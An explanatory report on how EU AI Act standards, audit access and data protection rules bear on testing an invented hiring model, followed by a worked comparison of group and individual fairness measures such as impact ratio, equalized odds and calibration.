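Sources disagree about when the EU adopted this regulation. It is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The title of an EU regulation of this kind normally gives the date it was signed, which would explain 8 July. Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry body, says Parliament and ministers held their formal votes in June, and *EU AI Act high-risk deadline moved to 2 December 2027* (2026) dates the ministers' approval to 29 June. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May, probably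 a mistake for 29 June.

The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk rules to depend on whether the standards were ready. Parliament and ministers agreed on fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman notes. Providers can plan around a fixed date, but the rules will now apply in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give Brussels more time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay does not change those demands.

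If the standards are late again, the Commission has alternatives. It said in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications at that stage, but that it could issue guidance and would reconsider if finished standards failed its review. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already written its own guide to robustness as a stopgap, though it is not legally binding.

The Omnibus also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This directly affects fairness testing because a provider cannot compare results by ethnicity without data on ethnicity, and European data protection law restricts the use of such data.

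### What the drafts cover

The drafts have been renumbered, which makes older guides confusing. AESIA's guide lists accuracy and robustness as a single draft, prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). By July 2026 that number referred to a draft on transparency, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Accuracy is now part 4 of the series, as listed in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and robustness is part 5.

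| Subject | Draft | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development in July 2026 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Split from robustness |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 (planned number) | German project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent to public enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| Privacy | None among the main drafts | Left mostly to data protection law |

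DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's project page, gives the date for robustness, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives the date for cybersecurity. The robustness part can presumably reuse text from the earlier combined draft. Even so, only 16 months separate the opening of the German project from the date when the rules apply to hiring tools, and the draft still has to go through the enquiry and the Commission's review.

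The gap on privacy exists because the Commission's request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, none of which sets a general limit on what a model may reveal about people. The cybersecurity draft comes closest, since its scope includes "confidentiality attacks", according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. That should cover attempts to extract training records from the hiring model, but it may not cover a chatbot that reveals someone's private phone number to a user who was not attacking it.

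Providers and deployers must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to personal data whatever a system's risk class under the AI Act. A provider could therefore follow every harmonised standard under the Act and still break data protection law. The GDPR requires data protection by design and, where the risk to people is high, an impact assessment before processing starts. It sets no numerical limit on the leakage of personal data, but assessors can use European guidance on when a model counts as anonymous.

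### International standards and the NIST framework

Many companies cite frameworks from outside this European system. An assessor needs to know whether each one sets a process (what an organisation must do), a method (how to measure something) or a limit (what result is good enough).

| Instrument | Subject | Process | Method | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI in an organisation | Yes | No | No |
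| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias in AI systems | No | Yes | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | No | Yes | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Risks of AI in general | Yes | In outline | No |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assess its risks, choose controls and review how well they work. ISO/IEC TR 24027 is a technical report that contains no requirements. It describes sources of bias and several ways to measure it, including comparisons of selection rates and of error rates. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. CEN and CENELEC adopted the document as a European report in 2023, according to AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*.

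The 24029 series is more specific. The first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), gives an overview. The second covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network's output cannot change within a stated range of inputs. ISO/IEC has circulated a draft of a third part on statistical methods, which estimate robustness by testing many inputs. A proof is stronger evidence because testing can miss rare failures, but proofs are often impractical for large networks, while testing works at any size. An assessor cannot use either approach to determine how robust a hiring tool should be.

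The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary and groups risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It lists privacy and the management of harmful bias among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, so it includes topics that the European drafts leave out. NIST deliberately left each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

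US employment practice does have a numerical limit, the four-fifths rule. This rule of thumb from 1978 treats it as a sign of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. A simple limit was possible because the rule covers one kind of decision and one measure. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework are written for any organisation to use with any system, which more or less rules out numerical limits.

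### What crosswalks can and cannot do

A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one framework to the parts of another. NIST has published several, including one made with Singapore's government to link its own framework to AI Verify. Crosswalks save work because a provider that has already documented its data sources for one framework can find where another requires the same information and see what it still has to write.

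They also help expose gaps. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the quality management duties in Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. It found that neither standard covers reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities and notified bodies. For testing and validation, ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the organisation's process and offers controls to choose from, whereas the Act requires each AI system to be tested and validated. BSI sells standards, so it has a commercial interest in presenting EN 18286 as necessary, but the Commission came to a similar view.

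The Commission assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption of conformity with Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable. It found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act treat risk and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO management standards define risk in terms of an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act addresses harm to people. If the hiring model wrongly rejects a few dozen qualified applicants, this may be a minor risk for an employer with plenty of other candidates, but each rejected applicant has lost a chance at a job. A crosswalk between the standard and the Act would put both kinds of risk assessment in the same row despite this difference.

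The same problem affects tests. Two frameworks may both require bias testing, which one provider does with a public question set such as BBQ and another by comparing selection rates. Both providers have met their framework's requirement, but their results are not comparable. Matching the two frameworks also cannot produce a limit if neither sets one.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

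Private organisations write and sell harmonised standards, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that these standards form part of EU law. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was failing to ensure openness and accountability in the AI standards. The Commission's reply of February 2026 is the fullest defence of the system.

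A standard on bias may have to settle which groups a provider must compare and how large a difference between them is acceptable. These are value judgments, on which engineers have no special authority. The Commission replied that it monitors the drafting, with seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, and reviews every standard before citing it. Parliament and member states can also formally object after citation. However, the Commission said that it may not interfere in technical content if a standard follows the proper procedure and meets the law's requirements. A cap on the difference between groups looks like technical content, and the Act contains no figure to check it against, so a lax cap might well pass the review. But if the committee sets no cap, each provider will choose its own, and providers are even less accountable to the public than JTC 21 is. The objection is therefore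 a better argument for political control over the limits than for leaving them out.

Critics also object to paying for the text. DIN (2026) sells the German edition of the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. That price is trivial for a provider but not for a rejected applicant or a small charity, especially if they need several standards to understand one system. In 2024, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only after citation. On that reasoning, the Commission has had to disclose EN 18286 since 14 October 2026.

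The Commission's argument is weaker for drafts. It said that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. The Greek standards body has put the text of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) on its website, so wider access is evidently possible at that stage. But the committee has made many of its choices before the enquiry, and the emergency measures allow it to postpone dealing with comments until after publication.

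The complaint about industry influence is harder to settle. Corporate Europe Observatory said a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Commission also said that the work needs industry's technical knowledge, and that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers. EU-funded bodies representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups follow the work. Small Business Standards leads the working group on the quality management standard, and the consumer body ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

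This shows that JTC 21 is not closed to other interests, but it is poor evidence about who has most influence. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, and "independents" could include consultants with industry clients. A count of experts also does not show who drafts the text or who can afford to attend every meeting. The Commission holds no official statistics on participation by sector and says that even its officials can see only which national body appointed each expert. Publishing the experts' employers and clients, as the complainant asked, would let outsiders check both sides' claims without excluding anyone.

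The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of finished standards was meaningful. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions that bind neither the Commission nor the standards bodies. The press release of 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), gives more prominence to the request for transparency than to the finding of no maladministration.

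The European Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the 2012 regulation that governs this process. Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of the industry group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. Parliament and the member states must still agree on it, and JTC 21 is meanwhile writing the AI standards under the existing rules.

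## Deciding what to test and what access is needed

Software that screens job applicants is usually a chain of steps, so an assessor first has to decide which steps to test. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes a typical chain. The software extracts facts from the CV and the job description, turns them into numbers, scores each applicant and shortlists those with the highest scores. A recruiter then makes the decision. If the first step garbles CVs laid out in two columns, good applicants will get poor scores even if the scoring model works correctly. An assessor who feeds clean test data straight into the scoring model would miss this problem.

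### The system, the people and the harm

The assessor should record the exact version and settings of the system. If the provider built it on another company's language model, that company can update the model without any change to the provider's code. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that evidence can go out of date when the model, the incoming data or the operating conditions change. Recording the supplier's model version and the test date helps readers judge whether the results might still apply.

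The same software can treat groups similarly at one employer and differently at another, because employers attract different applicants and set different thresholds. The assessor therefore needs to know who will use the system, for which jobs and on which applicants. Punzi and colleagues, for example, ask which languages a hiring tool accepts and how the provider checked any translation. Their toolkit turns the AI Act's main technical duties into 94 requirements and 488 questions. The toolkit is thorough, but a small provider could work on it for weeks without learning which questions matter most.

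Starting from the possible harms helps to narrow the list. With the invented hiring model, the obvious harm is that a qualified applicant loses a chance at a job. The privacy harm falls on the people whose old applications the provider used for training, who may never have applied to this employer. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that auditors learn about a system through a questionnaire or interviews with the company's staff. Staff know how the tool works but often don't know what happened to the people it rejected, so it is worth talking to some applicants too.

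### A template for claims

A template should include the people concerned, the measure and the evidence, as well as the system, property, conditions and limit that any claim needs. Here is the template filled in for the invented hiring model.

| | Fairness | Privacy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Version 1 of the invented model, at the employer's settings | The same | The same |
| Population | Applicants who state that they belong to group A or B | People whose applications are in the training data | All the employer's applicants |
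| Property | The model selects both groups at similar rates | Outsiders cannot tell whose applications trained the model | Typing errors rarely change a decision |
| Condition | One ordinary recruitment round | The outsider has a copy of the application and can query the model | One misspelling in each job title |
| Measure | Impact ratio | Share of training records identified, with 1% of other records wrongly flagged | Share of decisions that change |
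| Limit | At least 0.8 | At most 2% | At most 2% |
| Evidence | Decisions on 1,000 applicants | Results for 1,000 training records and 1,000 others | Decisions on 1,000 CVs, before and after |

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The 0.8 threshold comes from the US four-fifths rule. The privacy test is a form of membership inference, which checks whether someone can tell that a given record was in a model's training data. Random guessing would identify 1% of the training records in this test. Both 2% limits are invented, and a real provider would have to justify its own.

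A provider's claim that "the tool is unbiased" fills in only two rows of the template, both unclearly. "The tool" could mean the model alone or the whole process, including the recruiter. The most serious gap is that "unbiased" has no measure attached. The invented model selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, so its provider could call it unbiased. It also selects 50% of all applicants in group A and 44% in group B, so a critic could call it biased, and both would be using correct figures. Lam and colleagues say that audit criteria must be verifiable and let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion. Without a measure or a limit, no result could confirm or contradict this claim.

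Even a complete claim leaves open who has to prove it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose that 15 of the 1,000 decisions in the invented robustness test change. That is 1.5%, below the 2% limit, but if the true rate were exactly 2%, a random sample of this size would still show 15 or fewer changes about 15% of the time. A provider that had to prove the claim at the conventional 5% significance level would need 12 or fewer. If the assessor had to disprove the claim instead, 15 changes would not be evidence against it. The parties should agree on who carries the burden of proof, and how much doubt is tolerable, before anyone sees the results.

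### Levels of access

An assessor with black-box access can put questions to a system and see the answers, but nothing else. With white-box access, the assessor can also examine the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its intermediate calculations. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind each answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) added the term "outside-the-box" access for material outside the model itself, such as code, documents, training data and internal test results. This kind of access also includes talking to the developer's staff.

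| | Questions and answers only | The model's internals | Documents, data and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Whether results differ between groups on the assessor's test cases | Whether the model has encoded applicants' groups, and which inputs affect scores most | Who labelled applicants as qualified, whom the training data left out, and what happened in real use |
| Privacy | That the model leaks, if an attack succeeds | Whether it also leaks to an attacker who has the internals | Whether a record really was in the training data, and who can read stored applications |
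| Robustness | How much a chosen change affects results | Which small changes do most damage and, for some networks, proof that none in a given range matters | Whether the provider controls updates and has a fallback |

These kinds of access complement one another. An assessor cannot test the model using documents alone, or tell from the weights alone whether recruiters labelled the training examples fairly.

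The template shows what access an assessor needs to test a claim. Testing the invented robustness claim requires only queries. Testing the fairness claim requires the employer's records of decisions and groups, but no access to the system's internals. Testing the privacy claim requires queries and knowledge of which records the provider used for training, because the assessor cannot score the attack without it.

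### Whether queries are enough

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that query access was not enough, but outside auditors of the leading models had little else at the time. These systems accept far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones will cause trouble, and they miss rare failures. With access to the internals, they can calculate which small changes to an input push the output furthest towards an error. They can also examine components separately, for example to see whether a filter is hiding a fault in the model behind it. In addition, a developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

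Casper and colleagues also argued that internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, to show that a chatbot does not pander to users' politics, an auditor limited to queries can only collect examples in which it does not. The evidence would be stronger if a classifier could not recover the user's politics from the model's internal calculations. An assessor could look for ethnicity inside a hiring model in the same way, although finding it would not prove that the model uses it. They acknowledged that these methods were imperfect and hard to apply thoroughly to large models.

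Cen and Alur reached a more moderate conclusion later that year. They regard query access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, but think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. Queries provide evidence about the system itself, whereas a skewed dataset may not have produced a skewed model. The same queries also work on different kinds of model and cost less than inspecting each one. However, they cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

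The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with failures nobody has thought of, while Cen and Alur assume that someone has already set the criteria. Query access is enough to test the claim about misspelt job titles, but not a claim that no small change to a CV can ever reverse a decision. Audit reports should therefore state what access the auditor had, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

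### Trade secrets, security and personal data

Companies worry that auditors will leak their models or methods, so Casper and colleagues proposed several safeguards. Auditors could test a model's internals through an interface that never releases the weights, or develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. They could also work in a secure room at the company, much as nuclear inspectors visit the plants they check, and sign confidentiality terms like those in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues also argued that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

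These answers are good for a hiring model, whose weights few people besides competitors would want, but less complete for the most capable models, where a leak could enable serious misuse. Casper and colleagues conceded that designing a secure interface was still a research problem, because some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the model.

EU law gives outsiders access to data before model internals. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, which sets out the AI Act's rules for notified bodies, gives these assessors full access to training and test data where their task requires it. They can run their own tests if the provider's do not satisfy them. They can see the model's parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed, and subject to trade secret law. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives public authorities similar access to documents and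 data, but lets them demand source code only as a last resort. This order makes sense for assessing fairness, since assessors can often learn more from the data and the records of how people labelled it than from the weights.

However, the provider of a hiring tool normally assesses its own tool, so no notified body will use these powers before the tool goes on sale. The Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over some tools whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Office can inspect premises, question staff, order access to systems and appoint independent experts.

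A provider that buys its model from another company may not have enough access to it. Punzi and colleagues point out that the supplier of a general-purpose model must give regulators detailed documentation but has to give its customer only a high-level subset. The customer is the one that has to show that a hiring tool built on the model complies. The Act requires supplier and customer to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking this duty. A small provider will still have little bargaining power against a large AI company, so it should negotiate access before it builds the tool.

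### Real, pooled or synthetic test data

Real applications to the employer concerned are the most relevant test data, but the employer's past decisions on them may be wrong. If recruiters rejected good applicants from group B and the provider uses those decisions as the right answers, a model that repeats the mistake will look accurate. Punzi and colleagues' questions about who labelled the test data, and with what expertise, are useful here. A single employer may also have too few applicants from a small group to measure anything reliably.

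Pooling records from several customers, such as employers that use the same hiring model, gives a larger sample but can hide a problem at one of them.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First invented employer | 300 of 600 (50%) | 176 of 400 (44%) | 0.88 |
| Second invented employer | 200 of 400 (50%) | 228 of 600 (38%) | 0.76 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 404 of 1,000 (40.4%) | 0.81 |

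The pooled result meets the 0.8 limit even though the second employer's does not. An assessor who pools data should also report each customer's result, with a warning where the numbers are small.

Synthetic data, meaning made-up records, suits robustness tests and some fairness tests. An assessor can add misspellings to invented CVs, or create pairs that differ only in the applicant's name, without using a real person's application. But selection rates on synthetic CVs depend on what their author chose to put in them, so they cannot establish the impact ratio among an employer's real applicants. Synthetic CVs also cannot show whether the model leaks real applications from its training data. New York City's bias audit rules allow substitute test data when there are too few real records, which leaves room for misuse.

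Whichever kind they choose, assessors should withhold some test data from the provider to prevent it from tuning the model to the test. Notified bodies for medical devices already want this option. *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from their association, Team-NB, calls for access to manufacturers' data in line with data protection law and, where necessary, to independent datasets for further tests.

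### Sensitive attributes under EU law

A fairness test requires data on which group each person belongs to, but the GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) noted that age, sex and marital status are not on the list. An employer can therefore test for differences between men and women under the ordinary data protection rules, but needs a further legal basis to test for differences by ethnicity.

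Article 4a of the AI Act, which the Omnibus inserted in July 2026, provides one. It replaces a provision that covered only providers of high-risk systems, and also covers deployers and other AI systems and models. It already applies, so providers can start testing before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The Commission had proposed relaxing the legal test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but Parliament and ministers restored the stricter wording, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Europe's data protection authorities had asked for the stricter wording in January, the National Law Review reports.

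Anyone relying on Article 4a must meet all of its conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
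- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Under the first condition, whether a provider can justify collecting real applicants' ethnicity depends on how it words its claim. If it claims only that changing an applicant's name does not change the score, synthetic CVs can test that, so it will struggle to justify collecting the data. If it claims an impact ratio among real applicants, it has a much better case. Even then, it cannot freely reuse the data. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) concluded that, under the earlier provision, using data collected to correct recruitment bias for other purposes would break both the AI Act and the GDPR.

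The ban on access by other parties complicates independent assessment because Article 4a does not specify whether a third-party auditor counts as another party, and a cautious provider will assume so. To calculate the impact ratio, the auditor needs only to know how many people in each group applied and how many were selected. The provider could run the auditor's program on its own computers and release just those totals. Several employers could pool their totals for a test in the same way, as long as no group is so small that its totals identify someone. The auditor would still need a way to check that the provider had not altered or omitted any records.

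Deleting the records also means that nobody can repeat the test on them later. An assessor should therefore keep the totals, the program and a description of how the provider selected the data. Article 4a does not oblige applicants to disclose anything. In the invented example, the fairness claim does not cover the 100 people who did not state their group, and the assessor should report how many there were.

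## Testing fairness

The invented hiring model selects equally qualified applicants at the same rate in both groups, but it selects a smaller share of group B overall, and the people it selects from group B are less likely to be qualified. An assessor could base a fairness test on any of these three comparisons, but no useful model can pass all three tests when the groups differ in the share of applicants who are qualified.

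### Comparing groups

| Measure | Formula, for each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Selected ÷ all applicants | 300/600 = 50% | 176/400 = 44% |
| True positive rate | Qualified and selected ÷ all qualified | 240/300 = 80% | 128/160 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Unqualified and selected ÷ all unqualified | 60/300 = 20% | 48/240 = 20% |
| Precision | Qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 240/300 = 80% | 128/176 = 72.7% |

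The impact ratio is 44% divided by 50%, or 0.88, so the model meets the 0.8 limit in its fairness claim. Researchers call equal selection rates "demographic parity" or "statistical parity", and they call equal precision "predictive parity". *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the terms "equalized odds" for equal true and false positive rates and "equal opportunity" for equal true positive rates alone.

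In the usual notation, Y = 1 means that an applicant is qualified, Ŷ = 1 means that the model selects the applicant, and G is the applicant's group. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G), is the chance that a qualified applicant is selected. Precision, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G), is the chance that a selected applicant is qualified. Rates like these are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, for example, defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have a trait, rather than of the people who lack it. Under that definition, the invented model's rates would be 20% and 27.3%, and it would fail a test that it passes under the usual definition. A standard should therefore give each measure's formula as well as its name.

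### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the provider wants 80% precision in both groups, and still wants to select 80% of the qualified applicants in each. Group B has 160 qualified applicants, so the model must select 128 of them. For those 128 to be 80% of everyone selected from group B, the model must select 160 people in total, including only 32 of the group's 240 unqualified applicants. Group B's false positive rate would then fall to 13.3%, against 20% for group A, so unqualified applicants would be more likely to be selected in group A than in group B. The change would also cut group B's selection rate to 40% and the impact ratio to 0.80.

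Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general relation. With p as the share of a group that is qualified, it is:

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

The middle term is the number of unqualified people the model selects for each qualified person it selects, which is a quarter at 80% precision. For group A, p is 0.5, so the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B, p is 0.4, so the first term is two-thirds and the false positive rate is 13.3%. If precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the model never selects an unqualified applicant.

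Equal error rates also conflict with equal selection rates. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in qualification rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. Here that is 10% × 60%, or 6 points, which is the gap between 50% and 44%. The provider could close it by making the model unable to distinguish qualified from unqualified applicants, or by giving equally qualified people different chances depending on their group.

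Many systems produce a score rather than a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three fairness conditions for scores. The first is calibration, which requires, for example, that 70% of the people who score 0.7 in each group be qualified. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people do as well. They proved that a scoring system can meet all three only if the groups have equal qualification rates or the system predicts perfectly.

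Under calibration, the scores in a group must add up to the number of qualified people in it. If a share p of the group is qualified, and qualified people average x and unqualified people average y, then p = px + (1 − p)y, so y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). In the invented example, y would have to equal 1 − x for group A and two-thirds of 1 − x for group B. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if x is 1 and y is 0, meaning every score is exactly right. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three conditions requires coming close to one of the two exceptions. The proof applies to any method of scoring, so an employer could not avoid the conflict by replacing the model with recruiters.

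Both papers addressed the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed both claims in data on 6,150 defendants from one Florida county. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates.

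### The case for each measure

The case for equal selection rates is that groups should share opportunities in proportion to their numbers. Chouldechova considers the measure well suited to employment and admissions, where the law may require it. It is also the only one of the three measures that an assessor can calculate without knowing who is qualified. Hardt and colleagues object that an employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. The measure can also penalise accuracy. A perfect version of the invented model would select exactly the qualified applicants, 50% of group A and 40% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.80. If group B had one fewer qualified applicant, the ratio would fall below the limit even though every decision was correct.

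Equal error rates reflect the idea that equally qualified people deserve the same chance. A perfect model always passes, and Hardt and colleagues argue that the measure puts the burden of poor prediction on the decision-maker, who can respond by collecting better data. Which errors matter depends on the use. A false positive may put a defendant in jail, but in hiring it gives an unqualified applicant a chance, while a false negative denies a chance to a qualified one. Some philosophers look instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, as a sign of whether an institution cares equally about both groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hellman treats an unequal ratio as only suggestive, because it depends on the share of each group that is qualified. For example, the invented model has the same error rates in both groups, but it makes one false positive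 for each false negative in group A and 1.5 in group B.

Equal precision, like calibration, is based on the idea that a result should mean the same thing whoever it is about. Hedden argues that calibration is necessary for fairness, because otherwise the same score would be different evidence for different groups. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a recruiter who learned that 80% of those selected from group A were qualified, but only 73% from group B, would have a reason to discount group B's results. Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfect system could be calibrated for all of them.

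*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) shows that each of these measures can be written as a special case of equal opportunity, so the dispute is largely over what equal opportunity requires. For a hiring tool, the true positive rate seems the best main measure because it comes closest to measuring the main harm, a qualified person losing a chance at a job. Testers should also report selection rates as a check on the records of who was qualified. For a risk score that a doctor or judge will read as a probability, there is a stronger case for using calibration.

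No standard for every kind of system could choose the fairness measure in advance. Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment*, doubt that a single process could work for all uses, and suggest standardising each stage of development instead. Their checklist for the first stage covers which fairness technique is appropriate and why, and how the developers set their tolerance for bias. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, say that the parties to an audit need a common definition of fairness beforehand. A standard could fix the measure for a single use, such as hiring, or require providers to justify their choice before testing. In either case, the provider should publish the counts behind its percentages so that readers can calculate other measures.

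### Fairness to individuals

Group averages can hide arbitrary treatment of particular people. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) proposed that people who are similar for the purposes of a task should receive similar treatment. It assumes a distance between any two people, from 0 to 1, and requires that their chances of each outcome differ by no more than that distance. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, a model that selects one with 60% probability must select the other with between 55% and 65% probability. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) relates this to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency.

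The distance is hard to define. Two applicants with the same degree and experience may differ only in that one spent two years caring for a child. A fairness test should help to answer whether that makes them less similar, but someone has to decide this before the test can be run. Most of the moral judgement goes into setting the distances, after which an assessor can check the rule mechanically.

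Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask instead whether the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. With A as the group and U as the background causes that group membership does not affect, the prediction Ŷ must satisfy:

P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

Here X is everything else observed about the person, a is the person's actual group and a′ is any other group. Changing A in this calculation also changes whatever group membership caused. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A car insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges that group, even if it doesn't record race. Removing the sensitive attribute from the data therefore doesn't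 guarantee fairness.

To apply this test, the assessor needs a diagram of what causes what, and cannot confirm from the data alone that the diagram is correct. If group B has fewer qualified applicants because its members attended worse schools, group membership is a cause of qualification, so under this test the model generally may not rely on qualifications at all. Kusner and colleagues accept this, and say it makes the conflict between group measures irrelevant because a fair model should not be predicting the biased outcome. Most employers would find that hard to accept for a job that requires the qualifications. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection, also covered by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They argue that if studying mathematics is part of what society treats as male, nobody can change an applicant's sex in the diagram and hold its social meaning fixed.

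### Question sets and paired prompts

Language models are harder to test in practice because they write text and often make no decision that an assessor could count. An assessor can instead ask them questions that invite stereotypes, as BBQ does. Scoring varies. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), when a scene gives no evidence either way, the assessor measures how far the answers other than "unknown" lean towards the stereotype, on a scale from −1 to +1, and multiplies the result by those answers' share of the total. If a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 questions, follows the stereotype in eight and contradicts it in two, the lean is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6, and the bias score is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06.

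For scenes that contain the answer, *ImplicitBBQ* excludes "unknown" responses from its accuracy figure, on the grounds that they reflect poor reasoning rather than bias. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 appear to count such responses as errors. Two developers could therefore both report "accuracy" on BBQ-style questions but measure different things.

Paired prompts test something closer to a decision. The assessor writes two applications that differ only in the name, which suggests a different race or gender in each, and compares the results. This method comes from field studies in which researchers sent matched CVs to real employers. It needs few resources and no record of who is qualified, but a name also suggests social class and sometimes nationality, so the test measures the system's reaction to all of these together. It is also a weaker test than counterfactual fairness, because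 it changes the name but not the rest of the applicant's history.

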